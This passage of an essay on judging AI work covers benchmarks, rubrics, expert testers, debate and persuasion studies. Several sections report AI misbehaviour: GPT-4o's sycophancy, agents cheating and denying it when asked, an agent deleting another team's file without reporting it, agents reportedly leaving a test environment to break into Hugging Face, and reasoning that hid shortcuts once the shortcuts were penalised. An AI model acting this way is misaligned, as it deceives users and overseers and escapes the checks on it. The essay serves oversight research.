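| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's held-out version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
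| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 has the lowest public score of the five models and the highest held-out score. The new tasks may be harder, which would lower every score, but greater difficulty alone does not easily explain this change in ranking. Some of the other models' advantage on the public tasks may come from familiarity with them. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that private tests are worth having, but the comparison is a good reason to keep test material private.

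The choice of tasks matters even more than this. The Remote Labor Index also has people compare AI work with a paid professional's, using freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. That was the highest rate so far, up from 2.5% for the best system at the index's release, but still a small fraction of what models score on GDPval. Any figure for how often AI "matches professionals" therefore needs to come with the list of tasks behind it.

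Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and a third. They expect progress on the tests to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that a model could do the whole job.

### Rubrics that a model can apply

GDPval estimates that an average review costs $86 of a professional's time, compared with $361 for doing the task. Because human grading is expensive, the team trained a model to imitate the graders. It agreed with them 66% of the time, not far below the 71% rate at which they agreed with each other. It did worse on work by the stronger OpenAI models, perhaps because it was based on GPT-5 and models often rate their own answers higher.

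Another way to save experts' time is to have them write a rubric once and let a model apply it to any number of answers. Here is an invented example. Someone tells a chatbot that they have a headache after a fall, and a doctor writes four items for judging the reply:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains which symptoms need emergency care | 10 |
| Asks about blood-thinning medicine | 6 |
| Uses plain language | 4 |
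| Tells the person that it is safe to ignore any new symptoms | −8 |

A model judge reads the reply and marks each item yes or no. The score is the total points divided by the 20 available. A reply that meets the first and third items gets 14 points, or 70%. A more thorough reply that meets the first three but also includes the dangerous reassurance gets 12 points, or 60%.

The doctor exercises judgement by choosing the items and setting their points. If the rubric deducted only five points for the dangerous advice, the second reply would score 75% and rank first. The model judge could not correct that, because it would be applying the rubric properly. One remedy is to group related items and give credit only when a reply meets all of them. This is much stricter, because a reply with a 90% chance of meeting each of four independent items has only a 66% chance of meeting all four.

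Rubrics suit model judges because each item is a narrow question, the kind these judges handle best. Writing the rubric is the hard part, because the writer has to foresee the faults. Cohen, for example, did not see AARON's blunt line as a fault until he wanted portraits. Rubrics can also do harm if a developer trains a model to score well on them, for the same reason that any imperfect reward model can.

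### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on tasks its staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results with rubrics based on what Epoch expects of an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the items on average. Hong and colleagues warned against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier items. Epoch would have rejected every one of those tasks or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

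Their examples show why work that completes a high proportion of items can still be bad. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A report like that could have a clear question, tidy code and a readable chart, and still be wrong about those abilities.

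On a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a graph with too much information, although it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow. Epoch's own designer made a simple chart. The models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. The models had already mastered making basic charts, so Epoch removed that task from the test and began to automate it.

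The next generation of models received the same overall verdict. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's own index combining many benchmarks. In the same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* carried the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards".

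Both statements can be true, because one organisation's tasks and standards are not the industry's. The advantage of Epoch's test is that its staff know what the work is for and would have to use it, so they have a reason to notice a misleading conclusion that a stranger might accept. The drawback is that the result depends on the habits of one small research group.

### Experts as competitors

*TasteVal* is meant to measure research taste without expert judges. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The test supplies the problems and covers only experiment design and interpretation.

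It has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. A model called the Researcher decides which experiment to run and describes it in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Coder is the same in every run, so a Researcher gains nothing from being a good programmer. The cycle repeats until the Researcher has used 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours have passed.

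The Researcher can see each attempt's score on one set of data. The final result comes from a different set that it never sees, so tuning an answer to the visible score helps less. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret.

Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each task, worked through the same Coder with the same limits. They could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model reached the same score in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2.

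Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A second measure, based only on the quality of the final result, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no such acceleration. Models have recently become much faster at reaching a given result, while the quality of their final results has improved more steadily.

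A formula does the scoring, so there is no agreement between judges to report. The uncertainty comes mostly from the tasks, because there are only eight and a model's multiplier can differ enormously between them. The human standard also depends on how many people took part, since the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the average of each model's six runs with the best run by a human expert, which makes Opus 5.5's result more impressive.

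The experiment records show differences in method that the scores do not. The strongest human experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also bundled several training runs together, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. A supervisor who read these records could have given useful advice, even though the model was doing well.

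Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to label 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None of these submissions contained a structural component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions, so the result reflects the limits of 40-hour research tasks as much as those of the models.

Cohen worked without a score, and one further experiment comes closer to his position. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the visible scores. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The human experts did not try this version, and they might have done worse too. In almost every run, both models built their own test to replace the missing score.

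Choosing the problem is harder to score. In *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals in pairs. They raised agreement by letting the researchers discuss disagreements and revise their scores, and by keeping only judgements held with strong confidence. They estimated that a human researcher would match the preferred answer on 77% of the 92 remaining pairs. Fable 5 matched it on 60%, with a margin of about ten points either way.

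Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Cohen was choosing questions in this sense when he made his large changes to AARON, from abstract shapes to people and from line to colour.

### The update that "felt" wrong

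OpenAI has described a case in which it had to choose between expert testers' doubts about a model and measurements that looked good. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out the next day. In it, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up ratings. It promised to change the model's training and instructions, widen its evaluations and let more users test models before release. The explanation did not mention that anyone had been uneasy beforehand.

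OpenAI published a second, much fuller account on 2 May. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal in training. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the developers tested it separately.

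Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those with the update seemed to like it. Experienced model designers also talked to the model in sessions the company informally called "vibe checks". Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

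The company relied on the measurements. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that the testers' impressions had been "hinting at something important". It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the user tests looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

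This is good evidence that experts can notice a fault that a company's measurements miss. The user tests were especially poor at catching this one because people often like being agreed with. A tester who had worked with earlier versions could compare the new manner with the old one, much as Cohen could see repetition in AARON's pictures that a gallery visitor could not.

This evidence is limited because the testers did not identify the fault, and the company described their doubts only after it knew that the update had gone wrong. We also do not know how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. Suppose 10 of 100 updates are bad, and testers are uneasy about eight of the bad ones and 18 of the 90 good ones. Then 18 of the 26 updates that worried them would be good.

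| | Bad updates | Good updates | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers uneasy | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Testers satisfied | 2 | 72 | 3% |

In this example, an uneasy tester is usually wrong, but an update that made testers uneasy is more than ten times as likely to be bad as one that didn't. Delaying such updates for a few days to find out what is bothering the testers would make more sense than cancelling them all, which would waste a lot of good work. Developers such as OpenAI could replace the invented numbers with real ones by recording testers' verdicts before each launch and checking them a few months later.

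### Cohen's practice beside these designs

Cohen's way of judging AARON has more in common with OpenAI's hands-on testing than with any of the formal designs.

| | Cohen and AARON | GDPval | Rubric with a model judge | TasteVal | OpenAI's hands-on testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The program's author | Professionals in the same occupation | A model, using an expert's list | A scoring program; experts set the standard to beat | Experienced model designers |
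| What they judge | Pictures, in large batches | One finished task at a time | One answer at a time | The outcome of a series of experiments | Conversations with a new version |
| Are the criteria written down? | Mostly not | No fixed list, but graders give reasons | Yes, in advance | Yes, as a formula | Partly, in a published description of how models should behave |
| Is the judging blind? | No | Yes, though style can give the maker away | It can be | The formula ignores who did the work | No |
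| Acquaintance with the system | More than 40 years | None required | None required | None required | Often several versions |
| Power to change it | Complete | None | None | None | They can raise doubts before a launch |

None of the three formal designs would have revealed what bored Cohen in 2009, because each evaluates one task at a time. A model could give a thousand clients the same well-made marketing plan and win every comparison. GDPval's graders also cannot ask for a change and see whether it helps, which is how Cohen learned much of what he knew about AARON.

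His position also had a drawback, because he had a stake in the verdict. The formal designs separate the judge from the author and let other people check the verdict. Evaluators can use both approaches, provided that different people do the two jobs.

### A small protocol

A company that wants to know whether a new version of its writing assistant is better than the current one could use the following routine. It keeps three things that worked for Cohen: long acquaintance with the system, attention to whole bodies of output, and freedom to change the criteria. It adds blind paired comparisons, several judges, a fixed sample, and a log of the judges' reasons. The numbers in the routine are suggestions.

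1. Draw 200 requests at random from real use, after removing private details, and keep them secret from the people who train the model. Run each version once on every request and store all the answers, including the bad ones.
2. Put the two versions' answers side by side without names, file names or other obvious clues. Decide by a random draw which one goes on the left.
3. Give each pair to three judges who work separately. Each picks the better answer, writes a sentence or two explaining why, and guesses which version is new. The majority decides the pair.
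4. Ask two people who have used the system for months to read all 200 new answers together, knowing what they are. They write down anything that bothers them, however vague, and the company investigates it before the launch.
5. Every few months, read through the logged reasons and revise the written criteria. Date each revision and record why it happened.

The random draw in the second step matters because, without it, a program could score well without judging the designs. In the pilot for *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, three experts compared 250 pairs of designs, and the one they preferred was in the first position 95.6% of the time. A program that always picked the first design would have matched their choices just as often, and one that looked only for a telltale word in the file names would have matched them 91.2% of the time.

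In the third step, the judges give their reasons before they talk to one another. Discussion can improve a verdict, as Baig and colleagues intended, but afterwards the judges are no longer independent, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than if each had reached the same view alone. A company that wants a discussion can hold it later and keep both sets of verdicts.

Suppose the new version wins 110 of the 200 comparisons, or 55%. The standard error is the square root of 0.55 × 0.45/200, which is about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of 55%, from about 48% to 62%. The new version may well be better, but the result is also compatible with no difference or a slight decline. The new version would need at least 114 wins, or 57%, for the interval to exclude 50%.

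| Comparisons | 95% interval if the new version wins 55% |
|---|---|
| 200 | 48% to 62% |
| 400 | 50% to 60% |
| 800 | 52% to 58% |

If the true rate is 55%, a test with 200 comparisons has only about a 30% chance of reaching the 57% needed for a clear result. With 800 comparisons, the chance of a clear result rises to about 80%. The smaller test is therefore suited to finding large improvements and serious declines, but an unclear result from it does not prove that nothing has changed.

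The calculation assumes 200 different requests. Five judges who each compared the same 40 pairs would also produce 200 verdicts. But if their verdicts had a correlation of 0.4 with one another, they would be only as informative as about 77 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 44% and 66%. Extra judges make each verdict more reliable, but they can't replace extra requests.

Three judges who each compare 200 pairs give 600 verdicts. This takes 50 hours for short texts, at five minutes per comparison. If each verdict took 109 minutes, as a review did for GDPval's graders, it would take 1,090 hours. A company judging long reports would therefore have to use fewer pairs and accept a wider confidence interval. It could also use a model judge to remove the obvious failures and have the experts judge only the close cases.

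The fourth step is deliberately not blind. People who know a system well will often recognise it anyway, and they are useful because they know the older versions. Their impressions should not count towards the win rate, but they can suggest what to measure next. The testers' doubts about GPT-4o might have done this if someone had asked them to describe what felt off and then checked whether the model was agreeing with people too readily.

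### When the criteria change

When judges can change the criteria, it is harder to tell whether a system is improving. Suppose the company also compares each version with the same 200 answers by professional writers. In January the current version wins 60% of the time. By July the judges are tired of answers that all open the same way, so they add originality to the criteria. The new version then wins 52% of the time, and on a chart the assistant appears to have got worse.

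Because the company stored the January answers, the judges can compare them with the professionals' answers again under the July criteria. It can also ask them to judge the new version by the January criteria. The results might look like this:

| | January criteria | July criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | 60% | 44% |
| New version | 63% | 52% |

The new version is ahead in both columns, and the apparent decline came from the stricter standard. The company can now redraw its chart with 44% as the starting point. The eight-point gap is still uncertain, with a 95% interval of about −2 to 18 points if the two sets of verdicts are independent. Judging the two versions' answers side by side, as in the protocol, would usually settle whether the new version is better with fewer comparisons.

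Judges' standards can also change while the written criteria stay the same. To detect this, the company can mix some old pairs into each new batch without marking them. If judges who preferred the left-hand answer in 40 of 50 old pairs now prefer it in only 25, their standards have changed. Judges may remember a striking answer, so it helps to use different old pairs each time.

The sample of requests will also become outdated as people start using the assistant for other things and developers learn what scores well on the test. Replacing 50 of the 200 requests each round would keep the sample current and leave 150 in common with the previous round. The company would use those 150 to compare versions over time and all 200 to judge the current version.

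Cohen could easily have re-judged AARON's work if he had kept a random batch of pictures from each year. In 2009 he could have mixed pictures from 1995 and 2005 with new ones and looked at them without the dates. He might have been equally bored with AARON's shapes in all three batches, which would have meant his standards had risen. Or he might have found the older pictures fresher and learned that the program had become more repetitive.

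## What expert judgement of outputs cannot show

Judges who compare 200 answers from two versions of a writing assistant can learn which version people prefer, but they will probably not see a fault that occurs once in a thousand answers, however skilled they are. They can also miss a fault because they cannot recognise it in the work they are reading, or because it lies in something the system did while producing that work. AARON shared some of these problems, though they seldom mattered much for pictures.

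### Rare failures

Suppose a judge inspects 100 randomly chosen outputs and finds nothing wrong. If each output fails independently with probability p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^100. A program that fails 3% of the time would therefore pass this inspection about 5% of the time, since 0.97^100 ≈ 0.05.

Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate only if a system with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing a sample with no faults. Under the resulting "rule of three", a system that has produced n outputs without a fault could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

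| Outputs checked, all without a fault | Failure rate still possible | Failures per million outputs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Approving a sample of AARON's images could not have ruled out many bad ones later. Cohen expected the Pittsburgh installation to make about a million images in ten years. If he had approved 100 of them beforehand, 30,000 bad ones could still have followed, and he would not have been there to see them. They would have harmed nobody, but at about five minutes each, they would have been on the screen for a total of 104 days.

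If a chatbot answers a million medical questions and one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a hundred people receive dangerous advice. To show that the rate is no higher than that, doctors would have to read 30,000 answers without finding a dangerous one. At five minutes per answer, this would take 2,500 hours.

The rule also assumes that the judge recognises every fault. If a doctor notices only half of the dangerous answers, finding none in a sample of 100 is still consistent with a failure rate of about 6%. The rule applies only to a random sample, not to a dozen pictures picked for a gallery.

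Failures often cluster, which makes random sampling an inefficient way to find them. If a model always gives the wrong dose for one particular drug, and one question in a thousand concerns that drug, a random sample of 100 questions would miss the problem about 90% of the time. A pharmacist who suspected the problem could find it by asking one question about that drug.

Companies therefore also pay people to look for failures. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers 19 contests in which people tried to make models misbehave. Participants have held 8.5 million conversations with 147 models since September 2024. In the November 2026 contest, the most resistant model misbehaved on 0.3% of attempts. At that rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 74% chance of seeing no failure, so even a deliberate search can take many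 attempts. Nobody searched for AARON's failures this way, because it took no requests and nobody gained anything by making it draw badly.

### Work beyond the judge

In 2007 Cohen wrote that AARON's colour was more exciting and effective than any he had managed himself. He could still judge it because recognising good colour takes less skill than producing it, and because everything that mattered was visible on the paper.

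Experts cannot always check every step of a long mathematical proof, and one false step may invalidate it even if the rest is correct. In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined a very long written argument with large computer calculations. A panel of referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not check all the calculations.

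Hales and collaborators then rewrote the proof for proof-checking software, finishing in 2014. Such software requires the author to divide an argument into steps small enough for it to test against the rules of logic. If every step passes, a person can accept the conclusion without following the argument, provided that the checker works and the theorem means what the person thinks it means. AI systems now write proofs in this form too, so people can rely on a proof even if it is long or unfamiliar.

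The proviso about the theorem matters because a checker would accept a proof that every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime. There are no such numbers, so there are no exceptions. The problem is obvious in that example, but a real theorem may rest on a dozen technical assumptions, and it takes an expert to notice that two of them are never true together. *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that AI has moved the difficulty to questions of this kind. Even when a model can carry out the proof, the statistician still has to decide what is worth proving, which assumptions suit the scientific problem, and whether the result would mean anything.

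A research report consists largely of questions that formal proof can't settle. For example, if a report concludes that a new teaching method raised reading scores by five points, software can check the arithmetic but can't prove that the schools in the study were comparable, that the test measured reading, or that five points is enough to justify the cost. A machine-checked proof settles whether the conclusion follows from these premises, but a reader has reason to doubt the premises themselves.

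### Helping people judge what they cannot assess alone

One proposal is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), using scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general subject.

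The share of human judges who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition, the judges could question a single adviser that argued for one statement, which was false half the time. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance. When several people read the same debate and the researchers combined their verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

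Debate improved these judges' accuracy, but only to 57.6%, when guessing would score 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people. If that was the number, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this rise was not statistically significant in their own test.

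*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most chatbot users are in the position of the judges with a single adviser. It proposes giving the person a series of checks instead of asking for a single verdict. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose a check misses a false claim at most half the time and the person gets at most one check in ten wrong. A false claim then survives one round at most 60% of the time, and ten independent rounds at most 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, of the time. This works only where someone can devise such checks, and it is hard to think of ten independent checks on whether an essay is dull.

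When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the other side by default, but staff should first confirm that the claim meets certain requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for this job and reports that people worked faster with it and were more accurate than either people or the assistant alone. They sometimes relied on it too much but caught most of its mistakes. A reviewer with the case file can look up whether a document is there, whereas Carro's judges were choosing between two arguments about subjects they did not know.

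Planting errors can measure how much a reviewer misses. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment on whether an AI auditor helps machine-learning researchers find mistakes in a paper that an AI agent produced. A language model proposed 25 false changes per paper and labelled each as easy, medium or hard to find. The experimenters then removed duplicates and changes that nobody could have found in the time allowed.

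Planted errors can also help estimate how many genuine errors a reviewer missed. If a reviewer finds 15 of 25 planted errors, a 60% success rate, and finds six genuine errors at the same rate, there were about ten genuine errors and about four probably remain. This estimate is too low if genuine errors are harder to find than planted ones, which may well be true because the experimenters discarded planted errors that were nearly impossible to find.

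### Output that wins the judge over

AARON had no language and no information about who was looking, so it could not argue for its pictures. If Cohen liked a drawing, it was because of the drawing itself. A language model can influence a reader's judgement by explaining why its answer is right, responding to doubts and continuing for as long as the reader does.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive such models are. In most of their experiments, a member of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition,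 four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, with the AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

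The last row suggests that the AI's advantage came from how much it could say. Without limits, it wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

The listeners were very poor at telling true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

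In a further experiment, people talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject.

Most of this persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. This is somewhat reassuring about political opinions but less so about evaluation, because a judge's approval of a report stands even if the judge later changes their mind.

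These listeners were not experts assessing work in their own field, and the researchers had told the models to persuade them. Knowing more about the issue seems to help a little, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more beforehand and 7.0 among those who knew less. However, training a model on judges' approval can teach it to win them over without any instruction to do so, and is one route to over-optimisation. The users who liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update were judges of this kind.

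The experiment with limits suggests hiding the model's explanation until the judge has recorded a verdict on the work itself, and then capping the explanation's length. This precaution takes little effort. If the judge has a different opinion after reading the explanation, the evaluator will have both verdicts and can ask which fact made the difference.

### Conduct the output does not reveal

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test in which someone asks an AI agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. The agent deletes a large file that another team is still using, then finishes without filing a report. A judge who looked only at the free space would give the agent full marks.

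Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and runs each variant five times. A model's cheating rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The rates below come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker's launch in December.

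| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% of tasks, an agent at work would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At 4.1%, the chance would be over 98%. Real work may offer more or fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios, and 25 scenarios are too few to represent every kind of job, so the ranking is more informative than the exact figures.

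Experts who see only a model's answers cannot tell whether it stole them, and asking the model afterwards is not a reliable check. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the answers to a cybersecurity test.

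An evaluator can learn more by also examining how the agent did the work than by judging the output alone. *DiscoveryAgent* compares these approaches by testing AI auditors that look for false claims in research reports. The auditor has the report and the record of the research in one condition, and only the report in the other. The reports, the planted errors and the auditor are the same in both, so any difference in the number of errors found must come from the record.

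The record often includes the reasoning the model writes before it acts or answers. This reasoning is useful only as long as it still describes what the model is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the scoring penalised signs of shortcuts in the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that pointed to shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

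Someone who tracked only the words would have concluded that the training was working. But if the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, then unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the scoring excluded the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

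Google found the hidden shortcuts by inspecting the solutions, which worked because its researchers knew what a shortcut on those tasks looked like. An evaluator of a literature review or a business plan may not know what to look for, and the written reasoning may be the only sign that the model skipped the reading.

This problem was harmless in AARON's case. The program's pictures did not show that Cohen had limited its figures to roughly frontal views, or that its colour rules had become almost impossible to revise. But AARON had no score to raise and could not misreport its own work, and Cohen could read the code to find out how it had made something.

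### One program for forty years

Cohen changed AARON almost daily for long periods, so the program he was judging kept changing too. But he made every change himself, most were small, and what he had learned from the previous year's pictures usually still applied. AARON also did only one kind of work, in a field where he had been a professional since his youth.

Evaluators of frontier models have neither advantage. Gray Swan's tracker lists reports on five models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Experience with one model may not carry over to the company's next one. The three Google models in the table above have cheating rates of 8.0%, 18.6% and 62.8%, and a user who had learned to trust Gemini 4 Neon would be wrong to extend that trust to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

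Expert review takes more work when a model is used in many occupations. OpenAI's GDPval test covers 44 occupations, and a first review by a professional took 109 minutes on average. By the rule of three, ruling out a serious failure rate above 1% requires 300 outputs without a serious failure in each occupation, or 13,200 in all. Reviewing them would take about 24,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work for 24 people. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model, and the review would have to start again.

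A developer can save some of this effort by reusing its tests, but it can't store the kind of long familiarity that let Cohen recognise AARON's generators. If a model is retired after eight months, people may not have used it long enough to tire of its habits.

### Whether better model judges will close the gap

AARON got much better at whatever it could check, such as whether one body part was in front of another, but it could never check whether a picture was good. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a similar "growing chasm" in current AI performance between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

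Those rejections are good evidence that a gap existed when the agents wrote the papers, but weaker evidence that it is growing. Showing growth would require running the same test on several generations of models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly.

The argument that the gap will close starts from a plausible explanation of why it exists. When a computer can score the result, a developer can let a model attempt a task millions of times and reinforce whatever worked. Open-ended work has lacked such a score because expert verdicts are slow and expensive. A good enough model judge could score work on any subject, at any hour and for each new model, which would also ease the problems of breadth and pace. Models also become better critics as they get larger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that a judge can be less capable than the model it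 scores if it is first shown a debate about the answer.

Judging remains difficult because the work improves along with the judges. The same paper cites earlier research in which larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise. It also cites a study that used four games to test several ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate did best for a given difference in strength, but every method succeeded less often as that difference grew.

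Experiments with model judges also give mixed results. When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges instead of people, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop might be due to chance. Adding more model judges did not significantly help. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) warns that automated reviewers may repeat the errors of the research they review and cannot fully assess its scientific significance.

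Model judges seem likely to get better at detecting errors sooner than at judging whether a question was worth asking. If a judge flags the wrong control group in a report, a person can check the control group, even if they would never have noticed the mistake themselves. Developers can therefore measure whether judges are getting better at detecting errors, and train them on the answers. A verdict that the report's question was not worth asking can't be checked as directly, but developers can compare it with experts' opinions or wait some years to see what became of the idea. Agreement with experts can show that a judge is as good as they are, but once the judge starts to disagree with them, the comparison can't show whether it has surpassed them or gone wrong.
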